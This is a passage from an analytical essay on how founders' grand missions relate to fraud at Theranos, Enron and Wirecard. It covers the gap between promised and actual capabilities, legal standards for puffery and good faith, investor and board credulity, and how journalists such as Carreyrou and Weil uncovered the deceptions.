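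This suggests that a mission can contribute to fraud even if nobody finds it morally impressive, because a grander promise creates a larger gap. IESE Business School's *Crossing the line* (2023), a summary of the model, notes that founders who have publicly committed to an ambitious vision find it much harder to switch to a modest one. Enron's ambition to be the world's leading company could have had this effect as easily as Theranos's ambition to save lives.

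*Criminal Deception in Silicon Valley* (Weiss and Radoynovska, 2026) examines what founders do once the gap exists, using court data on Silicon Valley ventures whose founders faced fraud prosecutions between 2000 and 2023. It found that the founders built façades, meaning outward appearances of rapid growth that hid poor performance, and then had to perform and protect them. In the paper's terms, founders used surface façading for a minor gap, reinforced façading for a wide one and deep façading for an extreme one, each more sophisticated than the last. Since every founder in the sample had faced prosecution, the study provides little evidence about founders who face the same gap and admit it. There may be many of them, and their companies presumably shrink or close without attracting much attention.

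### Theranos: what was hoped, claimed and real

Theranos left an unusually good record of this change, because prosecutors could compare what Holmes told outsiders with what her staff knew at the time. The table below gives the prosecution's account, from the brief that the United States (2023) filed in Holmes's appeal, which cites trial exhibits and sworn testimony. The jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but did not rule separately on each statement.

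| Date | What Theranos hoped or promised to do | What Holmes said, or approved, about the present | What existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Give Walgreens and Safeway a "mini-lab" that would run any blood test from a fingerstick | Three drug companies had validated the Theranos system | Theranos had written the reports itself, and Pfizer and Schering-Plough had not validated the device |
| September 2013 | Run the vast majority of Walgreens customers' tests on a Theranos machine | Its devices "automate and miniaturize more than 1,000 laboratory tests" | Theranos had not validated a single test for patients on any of its devices |
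| December 2013 to January 2014 | Finish developing the minilab, the successor to the Edison | The minilab was already testing patients | Only the Edison did so, for no more than 12 kinds of test |
| June 2014 | Use a needle in the vein for fewer than 10 percent of Walgreens patients | Theranos bought no analysers from other companies | Other companies' machines ran most tests, and the share of vein draws never fell below 40 percent |
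| October 2015 | Win approval for the minilab from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices | Every test on offer could run on Theranos's own device | Theranos had stopped using its device for patients by July |

A dispute over some slides shows the change of tense most clearly. Holmes's lawyers argued that Ian Gibbons, a senior Theranos scientist, had told her in 2010 that the new device, then called the 4.0, could run any test. Prosecutors replied that his presentations from the time were explicitly about the future, and quoted the words "4.0 will be capable". Holmes may have mistaken his optimism for a report of success. But that would not explain why, more than three years later, she told investors that the machine was testing patients, which she conceded at trial it had never done.

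Theranos came under the pressure for proof that both models describe in the summer of 2013. Safeway was losing interest, and Walgreens had made its next payment depend on a launch that September. Surekha Gangakhedkar, the manager who later resigned over the launch, testified that one version of the device after another had persistent problems. When scientists objected, Holmes answered that she had made a promise to Walgreens and did not have much choice. She had made that promise when the device was still an idea, and she now used it as a reason to start testing patients with a machine that did not work well enough.

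Investors asked for details too. In January 2014 PFM, a hedge fund, sent Holmes and Balwani two pages of questions to avoid confusion about what the technology could do. According to the fund's managing partner, the answer was that the technology had no limitations. PFM invested, and a jury later found that Holmes had defrauded it and two other investors.

Theranos also staged demonstrations to support its claims. According to the Ninth Circuit, employees testified that important guests, including investors, sat in a room with an Edison or a minilab and believed it was analysing their blood. The device was running a "null protocol", a program that produced no result, while staff secretly tested some of the samples on other companies' machines. In Weiss and Radoynovska's terms, Theranos was performing a façade. Holmes later protected the façade by threatening former employees with lawsuits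 to keep them quiet.

After the *Wall Street Journal*'s first article, Holmes said on live television that every test Theranos offered "can run on our proprietary device" (last row of the table). A listener could take "can" to mean that the device was running the tests, or that it would be able to if the company chose to use it. Claims about new technology leave a lot of room for this kind of ambiguity. But according to testimony from one of Holmes's own witnesses, even the weaker claim was untrue. He said he would not have called Theranos capable of running about 200 tests on the minilab, because that would not have been accurate even in 2016. Balwani also worried about her public claims and told her so by text message.

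Not everything at Theranos happened gradually. In April 2010, three years before the launch, Holmes emailed Walgreens reports bearing the logos of Pfizer, GlaxoSmithKline and Schering-Plough, and described them as the companies' own independent assessments. At trial, she admitted adding the logos herself and said she had wanted to show that Theranos had done the work in partnership with the companies. Prosecutors said she had also strengthened the conclusions shortly before sending the reports. Pfizer had found a Theranos report "not believable" and told Holmes that it had no foreseeable use for the device.

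The reports are hard to reconcile with any account in which Holmes slid into deception without noticing, because they were false from the start and did not depend on employees turning a vision into a target. Some of her financial claims were also false when she made them. In December 2013 she told PFM that Theranos had already earned more than $200 million from military and drug-company projects. Prosecutors put the true total at less than $10 million, almost all of it from drug companies. Optimism about the future cannot explain the difference, because her figure was for past income.

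*Dominant Deceptions* therefore fits Theranos only in part. It helps explain why the claims about the machine grew and why so many staff repeated them. But in the company it studied, employees turned the founder's vision into false statements, whereas Holmes made many such statements herself. The model from Garud and colleagues fits her better, at least from 2013 onwards, when she had to choose between admitting a gap and denying it.

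### Enron: future profits in today's accounts

Enron reported expected future profits as current profits by using *mark-to-market accounting*. This method values a contract at what it is worth today, including the profit it is likely to bring in later, and records changes in that value as profit or loss straight away. It is legal and often sensible. A bank that holds shares can look up their price every evening, and that price is more useful to investors than what the bank paid years ago. In 1992 the Securities and Exchange Commission allowed Enron to use the method for its natural gas trading, and Enron later extended it to other businesses.

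In a made-up example, Enron agrees to supply a factory with gas for ten years at $10 million a year. It expects the gas to cost $8 million a year, so it expects a profit of $2 million a year, or $20 million in all. Under conventional accounting, Enron would report $2 million each year as it delivered the gas. Under mark-to-market accounting, it reports what all those future profits are worth today on the day it signs. Money next year is worth less than money now, so Enron discounts the future profits. If it discounts them by 10 percent a year, it reports about $12.3 million at signing and the remaining $7.7 million gradually over the ten years.

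Nobody knows what gas will cost in ten years. If Enron's managers assume that it will cost $7 million a year instead of $8 million, the profit on signing rises from $12.3 million to $18.4 million, even though they haven't delivered any more gas or received any more money. For gas delivered in the next year or two, an outsider can compare the assumption with market prices. For later years, Enron often had to rely on its own models, and its staff's bonuses could depend on the result. Enron also needed new and larger contracts each year to show growth, because it had already reported most of the profit from its existing ones.

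In July 2000, Enron and Blockbuster, then the best-known American chain of video rental shops, announced a 20-year agreement to send films to people's homes over Enron's fibre-optic network. The venture got no further than a small trial in a few American cities, but Enron reported profits from it of $53 million in the last quarter of 2000 and $58 million in the first quarter of 2001. The companies ended the agreement in March 2001, before the second of those quarters was over.

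Enron booked these profits by selling a claim on most of the venture's future earnings, for about $115 million, to an entity financed by a Canadian bank, CIBC. Enron had agreed to repay the bank if the venture failed, so the money was closer to a loan than to a sale. A sale price is better evidence of value than an in-house estimate only if the buyer takes the risk. Investors reading Enron's results could not easily tell that the profit came from films that almost nobody had yet paid to watch.

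This is very close to saying "we have" instead of "we will". An Enron executive could believe that video on demand had a great future, and millions of people do now watch films this way, but that did not mean Enron had earned $111 million from it.

Enron's broadband managers also presented unfinished work as complete when they told stock analysts in January 2000 that the network already had advanced software to control it. Much of that software was still in development. Kenneth Rice, one of the division's leaders, pleaded guilty to securities fraud in 2004 and admitted misleading investors about the network. Most of Enron's accounting, by contrast, involved real contracts and debatable estimates, which made it hard for outsiders to say exactly where aggressive forecasting ended and fraud began.

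### Wirecard: the false statement came first

Wirecard fits this process badly. Prosecutors allege that its managers reported revenue and bank balances that did not exist, rather than exaggerating a promise into a fact. If the allegations are true, the lie about the present came first and made the promise believable, because Braun's revenue target for 2025 looked like a continuation of the rapid growth Wirecard had reported for years.

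A gap between expectations and reality may still have created a motive. Prosecutors allege that Wirecard's real business had been losing money since 2015, while investors expected fast growth. But optimism about digital payments could not have gradually led anyone to believe that €1.9 billion was sitting in a bank account, and somebody had to forge the documents. Interpretive flexibility also explains little here, because a bank balance means the same thing to everyone.

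### Where the law draws the line

US courts do not treat every exaggeration as fraud. *Puffery* is praise or aspiration too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. "One tiny drop changes everything" is probably puffery when it stands alone, and so is Enron's banner about becoming the world's leading company, because it is unclear what would make either one false. The puffery rule gives companies a lot of freedom to describe their missions, since most mission statements contain little that anyone could prove untrue.

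An honest forecast is lawful, even if it turns out to be wildly wrong. It becomes fraudulent when someone uses it to get money without believing it, or while hiding facts that make it hopeless. By October 2014, Holmes was giving investors documents that predicted revenue of $140 million for that year. Theranos earned about $150,000. The documents also assumed that Theranos would be in 900 Walgreens stores in 2015, although Walgreens had cut its goal from 500 stores to 200 that August, according to the brief for the United States. These predictions misled investors about what Holmes knew when she made them.

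Calling a false claim a sales pitch does not protect it either. In the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Jesenik* (2025), a fraud case unrelated to Theranos, the judges approved the instructions a jury had used to decide whether claims in sales pitches and marketing materials were material, meaning important enough to influence an investor's decision. They also rejected an argument based on the investors' own carelessness. A founder who makes a specific false claim cannot defend it by saying that everyone expects founders to exaggerate, or that investors should have checked.

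Holmes's main defence was good faith. Wire fraud requires an intent to deceive, and a person who sincerely believes a statement does not intend to deceive by making it. Telecare Aware, a trade news site, reported that Judge Davila allowed the jurors to consider whether Holmes honestly believed what she said. Some evidence supported her defence, as scientists had given her encouraging reports, the FDA had approved one Theranos test in 2015, and she had never sold any of her shares.

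The defence depends on what she believed. If Holmes thought in January 2014 that the minilab was testing patients, she was mistaken but had not lied. If she thought only that it would do so one day, she knew her statement was false when she made it. John Bostic, one of the prosecutors, told the jury in his closing argument that "a lie is a lie at the moment that it's made" and that it did not matter whether Holmes intended to make it true later, according to BuzzFeed News.

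This was a prosecutor's argument, but the verdict is consistent with it. According to FindLaw, a juror called Kaatz said after the trial that the jurors "respected Elizabeth's belief in her technology, in her dream". They accepted that she believed in her mission and still convicted her of fraud on the counts concerning PFM and two other investors from 2014.

The split verdict also shows that the jurors judged the charges separately. They could not agree on the charges involving three people who had bought shares in late 2013, and they acquitted Holmes of defrauding patients. Juries do not give reasons, so any explanation is partly a guess. Holmes had dealt with the 2014 investors directly and had sent two of them the altered drug-company reports. Her connection with patients was less direct, since they mostly encountered Theranos through advertisements and Walgreens stores.

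Judge Davila explained in April 2023 that even a sincere belief in the technology would not have been enough, because several of Holmes's misstatements had nothing to do with whether the device worked (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motion for Release Pending Appeal*, 2023). She had misled investors about the company's finances, its use of other companies' machines, its partnership with Walgreens and its supposed validation by drug companies. Investors testified that they would have been shocked to learn about the other companies' machines. Theranos's use of them would have been just as important if the Edison had been excellent.

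The Ninth Circuit relied on similar reasoning when it upheld the convictions in 2025. The appeal was mostly about evidence, so the judges did not set a new rule on good faith. They agreed that parts of some former laboratory directors' testimony had been expert opinion, which the trial court should have handled under stricter rules, but they held that the error was harmless. For Kingshuk Das, the last of those directors, one reason was that prosecutors did not need his testimony about the Edison's accuracy to prove the other misstatements. The judges also allowed evidence from 2016, including a damning inspection report, because it was relevant to what Holmes had known earlier about the state of her laboratory.

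The worthiness of the goal is irrelevant to this defence. Someone who lies to investors because she expects the money to save thousands of lives may be completely convinced that she is morally justified, but she still intends to deceive them. In January 2014, Holmes could lawfully have told PFM that the Edison ran about a dozen tests, often badly, that other companies' machines did the rest, and that she expected the minilab to replace them all within a few years. PFM might have invested anyway, though surely at a much lower price.

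## Why did investors and directors accept the story without checking it?

PFM put its questions to Theranos in writing. Other investors asked for much less, and some of them invested more. Fortune (2018) lists losses of $150 million for the Walton family, heirs to the founder of Walmart, and $125 million for the media owner Rupert Murdoch. The Cox family, who also own media companies, and the family of Betsy DeVos, later the US education secretary, lost $100 million each, while PFM lost $96 million. These investors had lawyers, advisers and long business experience, so financial naivety does not explain why they checked so little.

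A mission that makes the market look enormous can make checking seem unnecessary, because investors will accept a low chance of success. A $10 million investment that might return $1 billion breaks even on average if the chance of success is only 1 percent, so it hardly seems worth checking whether the chance is 5 percent or 15. This reasoning works for ordinary risks, such as slow development. But if the product doesn't work at all, the chance is close to zero, and an independent test costing $100,000 might show that.

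Grand goals also take a long time, so early losses can look like part of a patient plan. Asking for audited accounts can feel petty when the conversation is about saving lives. Investors also take comfort from one another, and if each assumes that the others have checked the company, nobody checks it. According to a commentary in Fortune (2016), when respected people back a company, others often assume they have "done our homework for us".

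### What Theranos's investors asked for

Dan Mosley, a lawyer to wealthy families, asked Holmes for audited financial statements in 2014. Theranos never produced any, but he invested $6 million and sent Holmes a gushing email of thanks, according to The Irish Times' *Theranos trial exposes investors’ carelessness in dealing with Holmes*. Bryan Tolbert's firm had put in $5 million the year before without a detailed grasp of the technology. Chris Lucas, whose venture capital firm invested about $7 million, was not shown the company's financial information. Holmes told him a leak could let competitors crush Theranos.

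Lisa Peterson, who handled the DeVos family's investments, testified that she had not visited a Theranos testing centre, called anyone at Walgreens or hired outside experts. She was afraid that Holmes would cut the family out of the deal. "If we did too much, we wouldn't be invited back to invest," she said.

Peterson was describing a fear of missing out on a profit, which any fashionable company can exploit. But the mission may have made it easier for Holmes to choose investors who would ask for little. According to Bloomberg's *How Elizabeth Holmes Lured Rich Families to Back Theranos*, Peterson testified that Holmes sought out very rich families to avoid pressure from larger investment firms to go public. Holmes said she wanted people who would not expect a return soon. By letting Theranos stay private, these investors also helped it avoid an important check, since companies listed on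 an American stock exchange must publish audited accounts and private ones usually don't.

Forged documents are a strong rival explanation. Mosley and the DeVos family's firm had received the drug-company reports that Holmes had altered. Mosley thought Pfizer had written one of them, and he considered it his most extensive evidence that the technology was reliable. The Ninth Circuit's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025) notes that investors found it significant that large, independent companies were vouching for Theranos. When Holmes's lawyer pressed Peterson on her lack of research, she replied that he was judging investors who had not received complete information. Holmes did lie to these investors, but Mosley conceded that he had never directly asked her whether a drug company had written the report, and a call to Pfizer would probably have exposed the forgery.

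Walgreens's involvement also reassured investors, but it is not clear that Walgreens had tested the machine either. Its former finance chief admitted at the trial that he did not know whether the company had ever had a Theranos device in its offices to test before it agreed to the partnership. Johns Hopkins University also looked at the technology but, according to the brief for the United States, never validated the device and relied on information from Theranos. An investor who trusted Walgreens or Johns Hopkins was therefore relying largely on Theranos's own claims.

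### The investors who declined

Some investors who specialised in health turned Theranos down early. In 2004, Holmes visited MedVenture Associates, a medical-technology investment firm. Its managing partner, Annette Campbell-White, later told the *Wall Street Journal* that Holmes spoke in very general terms about how her tests would "change mankind" and gave no technical details. Fierce Biotech's *Theranos jumps the gun on innovation, pushes proprietary tech without proof* summarises Campbell-White's account, in which the firm asked how the product would differ from Abaxis's portable blood-testing device, and Holmes grew uncomfortable and left after about an hour. Theranos denied that Holmes would leave a meeting abruptly and suggested that MedVenture's investment in Abaxis had influenced Campbell-White's memory. Campbell-White said the firm had sold that investment years before the meeting.

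Google Ventures declined to invest in Theranos in 2013. Its founder, Bill Maris, said there was "so much hand-waving" that his team couldn't work out what the technology did, according to Business Insider's *Bill Maris* (2015). So one of its life-science staff went to a Walgreens and ordered a test. Theranos wanted more than a drop of blood. He refused a full draw from the vein, and a week later the company called him back to ask for more blood. Maris told this story days after the *Journal* had exposed Theranos, when investors who had stayed out had reason to make themselves look shrewd. But his account is specific, and the check he described cost almost nothing.

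PFM's managing partner, Brian Grossman, had a similar experience when he took a test at Walgreens and staff drew blood from his vein. Holmes and Balwani falsely assured him that Theranos's own device had still run the test. Google Ventures treated the extra blood as evidence about the machine, while PFM accepted the company's explanation. PFM specialized in health, and Holmes's lawyers spent nearly two days of her trial showing how much research it had done, The Almanac (2021) reported. Its mistake seems to have resulted much more from direct lies than from the mission.

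Even careful investors rely on other people's checks. Maris said that Google Ventures usually invests in biotechnology alongside specialist funds for added reassurance (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Why Blood Test Startup Theranos Raised Money So Easily*). This is sensible if the other funds understand the science, but the families who backed Theranos relied on people who knew no more about blood tests than they did.

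Scientists at drug companies were harder to impress. Shane Weber of Pfizer wrote in a 2008 memo that Theranos's answers to his technical questions were "oblique, deflective or evasive" and recommended that Pfizer stop working with the company. Constance Cullen of Schering-Plough found Holmes "cagey" and stopped answering her emails. These scientists had expertise, but their incentives also differed from those of investors. A customer needs the device to work, whereas an investor can make paper gains for years if later investors keep paying higher prices.

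### A board of statesmen

George Shultz, the former secretary of state, met Holmes in 2011 for what was meant to be a ten-minute conversation. It lasted two and a half hours, according to Fortune (2014), and he joined the board that month. He was excited about what the technology could do for health care and struck by Holmes's "purity of motivation".

Shultz then introduced nearly all the other outside directors to the company. They included two more former cabinet secretaries, Henry Kissinger and William Perry, two former senators, a retired admiral, a retired general, and former heads of a bank and an engineering firm. Fortune (2015) reported that the board had 12 members by October 2015. One was a surgeon by training and another a former epidemiologist, but none of the outside directors had made a career in laboratory testing.

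Shultz's trust in Holmes is a clear example of the halo effect. He may have been right that she wanted to help patients, but her motives were not evidence that the Edison worked. In a 2017 deposition in an investor's lawsuit, he was asked about the allegation that Theranos used existing technology for its tests. "I didn't probe into it. It didn't occur to me," he testified (Bloomberg, 2017). Admiral Gary Roughead said in his own deposition that he did not have the information to tell whether such claims were true, MedCity News reported.

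James Mattis, the general, had no medical background either. He testified that Holmes wanted him to advise her on leadership and team building. According to CBS News, he invested $85,000 of his savings, and Theranos paid him $150,000 a year as a director. The fee gave him a financial reason to stay on good terms with Holmes. But Court TV's *Former US defense secretary testifies in Holmes fraud trial* reports that he said he had offered to serve for nothing because "I believe in what you are doing". KRDO reported that he had thought the tests ran on Theranos's own analysers.

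IMD's *Theranos founder fooled investors with the promise to revolutionize healthcare* (2018) suggests that the directors may have avoided discussing the technology because groups tend to talk about what their members already know. This is speculation, though it fits the testimony. But nobody needs medical training to ask which machine runs the tests. Dick Kovacevich, the former banker, asked this in an email to Holmes and the board after the *Journal*'s article appeared. According to KTVU's *Former Secretary of Defense James Mattis testifies in Theranos trial*, Holmes replied that Theranos was moving from a "traditional laboratory framework" to an "FDA framework", which did not answer his question.

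The directors could not have forced Holmes to give a better answer, because each of her shares carried 100 votes. Few outsiders worried about this at the time. Damodaran (2015), a finance professor's blog, gives two reasons why people pay little attention to how start-ups are governed. Founders have their own wealth at stake, and venture capitalists can protect themselves because they usually help run the company. Many of the largest investments in Theranos came from families who neither helped run the company nor protected themselves.

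The mission therefore seems to have mattered most in the boardroom, where it persuaded eminent people to vouch for something they could not assess. It affected investors partly through these directors, whose names reassured them. The lies and forgeries are enough to explain why investors who asked serious questions accepted the story. Fear of losing their place in the deal probably influenced those who asked very little at least as much as the wish to improve health care did. Auditors cannot be blamed for misleading investors, because Theranos had no audited accounts to show them.

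### Do visionary leaders sway professionals?

Theranos's directors lacked expertise in its industry, but experienced boards also too readily trust impressive leaders. Rakesh Khurana, then at Harvard Business School, studied how the 850 largest American public companies chose chief executives. He concluded that boards had come to look for a charismatic saviour, and that business people had borrowed words such as "vision" and "mission" from religion.

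Harvard Magazine's *The Cult of the Charismatic CEO* describes Khurana's main example, the telephone company AT&T. In 1997 its board passed over an insider who knew the industry well and hired Michael Armstrong, a celebrated executive from outside. AT&T's market value rose by $4 billion that day. Four years later its debts had grown from $6.7 billion to $67 billion. In December 2000, after a year in which the shares had fallen from $60 to $18, the directors reviewed Armstrong's performance and gave him a standing ovation. None of this required fraud. Khurana's research also found that chief executives had no stable effect on their companies' results, so the boards were paying heavily for an effect that may not exist.

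*In Charisma We Trust* (Fanelli, Misangyi and Tosi, 2009) tested whether visionary language affects securities analysts, who advise investors on which shares to buy. The study covered 367 changes of chief executive at American companies between 1990 and 1999, and examined the first shareholder letter each new chief signed. It focused on new chiefs because analysts could not yet judge them on their results in the job.

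The researchers sorted the sentences in each letter into three topics: the past, plans for the future, and the company's people and strengths. Software then counted words associated with charisma in leadership theory. These were negative words about the past ("sluggish"), moral or emotional words about the future ("duty", "passion"), and supportive words about staff, shareholders and others. A letter's score was the share of its words on these lists. The average was about 4 percent.

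Analysts gave more favorable recommendations over the following year to companies with more charismatic letters, and disagreed less with one another about them. This pattern held after the researchers controlled for past profits, press coverage of the new chief and many other factors, but the effects were small. Charismatic language accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in recommendations over six months and 1 percent over a year. The researchers estimated that a letter one standard deviation more charismatic than average improved a recommendation by roughly a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

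Charismatic letters were also associated with larger errors in analysts' forecasts of earnings per share over a full year, though there was no clear effect at six months. Analysts forecast higher earnings for companies with charismatic letters, but those companies did not earn more. When the researchers divided the analysts by past accuracy, they found the link only in the less accurate half. They calculate that charismatic language explains 17 percent of the variation in errors over the year. That figure is hard to reconcile with the very small coefficient they report, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

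The study doesn't measure a moral mission directly. More than two-fifths of the words counted came from a list about stakeholders, with entries like "empowerment" and "accountability", so a dull letter could score well. A company that writes such letters may also court analysts in other ways. But the study covers hundreds of ordinary companies, so it is a useful check on stories about famous frauds. It suggests that a vision slightly sways professionals, mostly those who are worse at their jobs.

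### Enron: fees and audited accounts

In October 2001, two months before Enron's bankruptcy, 16 of the 17 analysts who followed the company still rated its shares a "buy" or "strong buy". They had little excuse for not asking how Enron made its money, because someone had already asked that question in front of them.

On 17 April 2001, when Enron's advertising slogan was "Ask why", Skilling held a conference call about the company's first-quarter results. Enron had published its earnings without a balance sheet, which lists what a company owns and owes, or a cash flow statement, which records money coming in and going out. Richard Grubman, of the hedge fund Highfields Capital, complained that Enron was the only financial institution that could not produce these with its earnings. Skilling thanked him and called him an "asshole".

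Grubman was right to ask for a cash flow statement, because it can show that a company has reported profits without receiving the money. That was a large part of what was wrong at Enron. But his fund was betting that the shares would fall, so admirers of the company could dismiss him as an enemy. Skilling relied on his reputation as the cleverest man in the industry rather than on any higher purpose. That image had plenty of outside support. Tourish and Vatcha count eleven case studies of Enron by Harvard Business School faculty, all of them admiring.

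Money explains the analysts' ratings better than admiration does. Most worked for banks that earned fees from Enron, or hoped to. In 1998 two bankers at Merrill Lynch complained to the firm's president that Enron had left Merrill out of a share offering because it disliked the firm's analyst, John Olson, who was lukewarm about the company. Olson left that summer, and his successor raised the rating. Merrill denied that it had traded its research for business. Analysts at American banks also rarely issued "sell" ratings in those years, so the near-unanimous "buy" ratings for Enron were weaker evidence of approval than they seem.

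Enron's accounts also had the approval of Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, which gave the firm good reason to keep its client happy. Even so, it was normal for analysts to trust audited figures.

Unlike Theranos's directors, Enron's had relevant expertise. Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the audit committee, was an accounting professor and a former dean of Stanford's business school. In 1999 the directors nevertheless waived the company's code of conduct so that Fastow could run partnerships that did business with Enron. Each director received roughly $350,000 a year in cash and shares.

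Enron's mission explains little that the fees, the audits and the directors' pay don't already explain. It may have helped analysts believe in rapid growth and made them embarrassed to admit that they didn't understand the business. But they would probably have recommended a duller company too if it had reported the same profits and paid the same banking fees.

### Wirecard: forged balances and a national favourite

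Wirecard's defenders had more warning than Enron's, because the *Financial Times* published detailed allegations about its accounts in early 2019. Heike Pauls, an analyst at Commerzbank, dismissed the reporting as "fake news" and kept recommending the shares. Her bank was also one of Wirecard's lenders. Alexander Schütz, an Austrian fund manager who sat on Deutsche Bank's supervisory board, wrote to Braun that he had bought Wirecard shares and urged him to finish the newspaper off. Schütz later apologised.

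In April 2019 Wirecard announced that SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, would arrange a €900 million investment in bonds convertible into shares. The announcement reassured other shareholders, who could reasonably suppose that SoftBank had looked closely at the company. But the money came from a fund backed by SoftBank executives and an Abu Dhabi state investor, not from SoftBank itself. Later that year Credit Suisse, a Swiss bank, sold new bonds linked to the investment, which let the fund's backers take their money out at a profit. Outsiders could therefore tell much less than they thought from SoftBank's name about how much the original backers were prepared to lose.

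Auditors and regulators gave investors similar reassurance. EY, another of the big accounting firms, had approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade. In February 2019 Germany's financial regulator banned new bets against the shares for two months, and many people took this as a sign that the critics were at fault. Some funds also had to own Wirecard. Once it joined the DAX, any fund that copied the index had to buy the shares, whether or not the manager believed in a cashless future.

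Forgery is the strongest rival explanation. Most shareholders could not ask a bank in Asia for Wirecard's balance, so they relied on its auditor, EY, to do so. EY reportedly failed for several years to get confirmation directly from a Singapore bank that was supposed to hold large sums, and accepted documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead. EY has said that it was the victim of an elaborate fraud. Whether or not that defence is sound, a clean audit report could mislead shareholders even if Wirecard's mission had no influence on them.

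The national story probably added more to people's trust in Wirecard than the mission did at Enron, though less than Theranos's mission did among its directors. It can help explain why so many people dismissed specific allegations about Wirecard's false balances, though it cannot account for the balances themselves. Germans who were proud of their new technology company could see the critics as foreign speculators attacking it, and some of those critics did stand to profit if the shares fell.

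Under pressure from investors, Wirecard's supervisory board eventually hired a second accounting firm, KPMG, to examine the disputed business. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not confirm that the revenue from third-party partners existed. In June, the two Philippine banks that supposedly held the missing €1.9 billion said Wirecard was not a customer.

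## Why did most journalists repeat the story, and how did a few disprove it?

A mission makes a company much easier to write about because it gives a reporter a main character, a cause and an ending to look forward to. A balance sheet provides none of these, and neither does an assay (a chemical procedure that measures a substance in blood). Discoveries in Health Policy (2014), a blog whose author kept a log of articles about Theranos, lists one from June 2006 headlined "The Lifesaver". Theranos was three years old and had no product on sale, but the article's subtitle included the claim that Holmes "just might end up saving hundreds of thousands of lives".

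### Theranos: the question about needles

Holmes became famous through a *Fortune* cover story, *This CEO is out for blood* (Parloff, 2014). It begins with Holmes at 19, telling her chemical engineering professor that they should start a company. It then goes back to a letter she wrote at nine about wanting to discover something new, and ends with the professor, who had given up two endowed chairs to work for her, wishing he were her age. Parloff wrote that her ideas, such as finger pricks, low prices and drugstore locations, had seemed unrelated to him until her talk of a "mission" unified them. The mission therefore gave him a way to organise his article as well as a reason to admire the company.

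Parloff's article did include doubts. About halfway through, a cancer doctor who advised Quest Diagnostics, a rival laboratory company, complained that he did not know what Theranos was measuring or how. But Parloff also wrongly told readers that Theranos offered more than 200 tests without a syringe and that it bought no analysers from other companies.

Eighteen months later, in *How Theranos Misled Me*, Parloff (2015) went back through his notes to find out why he had made what he called a "whopping false statement". Theranos's website had listed 214 tests when he finished his research, and he had assumed that the company's own device ran them all. He had also heard that some customers had to have blood drawn from a vein, and had asked Holmes why. She said Theranos was growing and used ordinary blood draws to handle the volume of samples. Parloff couldn't see how that would help, so he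 asked again later, and the company told him the question touched on trade secrets. He left these exchanges out of the profile.

Parloff believes Holmes intentionally misled him without quite lying, and he blames himself for not pressing her. The mission explains only part of his mistake, since a claim of trade secrecy can deter even a reporter with no interest in preventive medicine from asking further. Parloff also had what appeared to be validation studies for scores of tests, but he lacked the expertise to assess them. Perhaps the mission mainly made the article feel complete without an answer about the needles.

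Other journalists then followed *Fortune*. *The Fortune cover that may lead to a guilty verdict* (Roush, 2021) quotes a *Washington Post* article about the "flood of equally awed and flawed stories" in *Forbes*, the *New Yorker*, *USA Today* and elsewhere. According to *Arkansas Business*, Theranos put reprints of Parloff's profile into the packets it sent out to solicit more support. People could now mistake a false number from Theranos for the finding of an independent magazine.

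According to John Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood*, his investigation for the *Wall Street Journal* began when a sceptical pathologist who wrote a blog contacted him. The pathologist had read the *New Yorker* profile of Holmes, which called her description of her technology "comically vague". Carreyrou then had to check which machines ran Theranos's tests and whether the results were right.

A former senior employee told Carreyrou that in December 2014 Theranos was using its own device for only about 15 of the tests it offered, and three other former employees generally corroborated this. To check whether the results were accurate, he went to Arizona, where Theranos had most of its centres, and spoke to doctors whose patients had received alarming results that other laboratories did not confirm. He also had his own blood tested by both Theranos and LabCorp, a conventional laboratory, and several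 of the results disagreed. One person's results are weak evidence, because results vary between good laboratories too, but these were consistent with what the doctors and former employees had told him.

Admiring reporters had found Holmes easy to reach. But when Carreyrou asked for an interview in April 2015, the company put him off for two months and then sent a group of lawyers to the *Journal*'s offices, according to a magazine article reposted on the blog Really Duck Soup (2016). According to *Bad Blood*, Holmes also appealed to Rupert Murdoch, who controlled the newspaper and was one of her largest investors, but he declined to intervene.

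A week after the *Journal* published, Theranos replied that it had been running more than 80 tests from finger pricks in December 2014, nearly all with "proprietary technologies". That phrase probably covered the company's altered commercial machines as well as the Edison. In December 2015, Parloff still thought that Carreyrou's evidence of unreliable results was weaker than his evidence that the company had exaggerated. Theranos withdrew the Edison's results in 2016, confirming Carreyrou's reporting that they were unreliable.

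### Enron: the figures were public

Journalists admired Enron even though it had no humanitarian cause. *The Power Merchant* (O'Reilly, 2000), published in *Fortune* that April, compared other energy companies to old couples shuffling about at a country-club dance, and Enron to a young Elvis Presley crashing through the skylight in a gold suit. In this story, Enron is the hero, free markets are the cause, and the villains are merely dull. Enron's leaders saw themselves in much the same way. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that the executive committee's favourite idea for a new slogan at around that time was "World's coolest company".

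*Fortune*'s "most innovative" award seemed to support this view independently, but the magazine's reporters had not investigated whether Enron deserved it. People in the industry voted for the winner, as Columbia Journalism Review's *Enron* (2002) notes, so the award measured Enron's reputation, which magazine articles had helped to create. Enron announced its sixth win in a press release, giving reporters one more reason to call it innovative.

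Reporters also relied on stock analysts, whose banks wanted Enron's fees. In April 2000 Rebecca Smith of the *Wall Street Journal* wrote an article on Enron's quarterly earnings that included praise from two analysts and from Skilling, but no sceptics. Smith, who later helped to expose the company, said she had thought it might fail because it was too ambitious but had never suspected that its financial structure was corrupt. Her colleague Jonathan Weil said that financial journalists of the 1990s had too often "outsourced their critical thinking skills to Wall Street analysts".

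In July 2000 a source suggested that Weil look at Enron and Dynegy, another energy trader. He spent two months learning how companies account for energy contracts, and published his article on 20 September in a section of the *Journal* that appeared only in Texas. The full text survives in a collection of Enron's internal emails on Hugging Face, a data-sharing site.

Weil looked for unrealised gains, the profits that mark-to-market accounting had let Enron report before any cash arrived. He could work these out by comparing the value of Enron's contracts on its balance sheet from one quarter to the next. In the second quarter of 2000, Enron booked $747 million of these gains. Its total earnings before interest and taxes were $609 million, so without the gains it would have reported a loss. Enron confirmed the figure. An employee who forwarded the article to colleagues said that it had apparently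 lowered the share price by $10, and that some of the company's commercial staff wanted to use the same accounting in their own business.

The *Journal* never ran the article in its national edition or ordered a follow-up. But a friend mentioned it to James Chanos, who ran an investment firm that bet against overvalued shares. He read Enron's filings, bet against the company that November and told Bethany McLean of *Fortune* about it early the next year.

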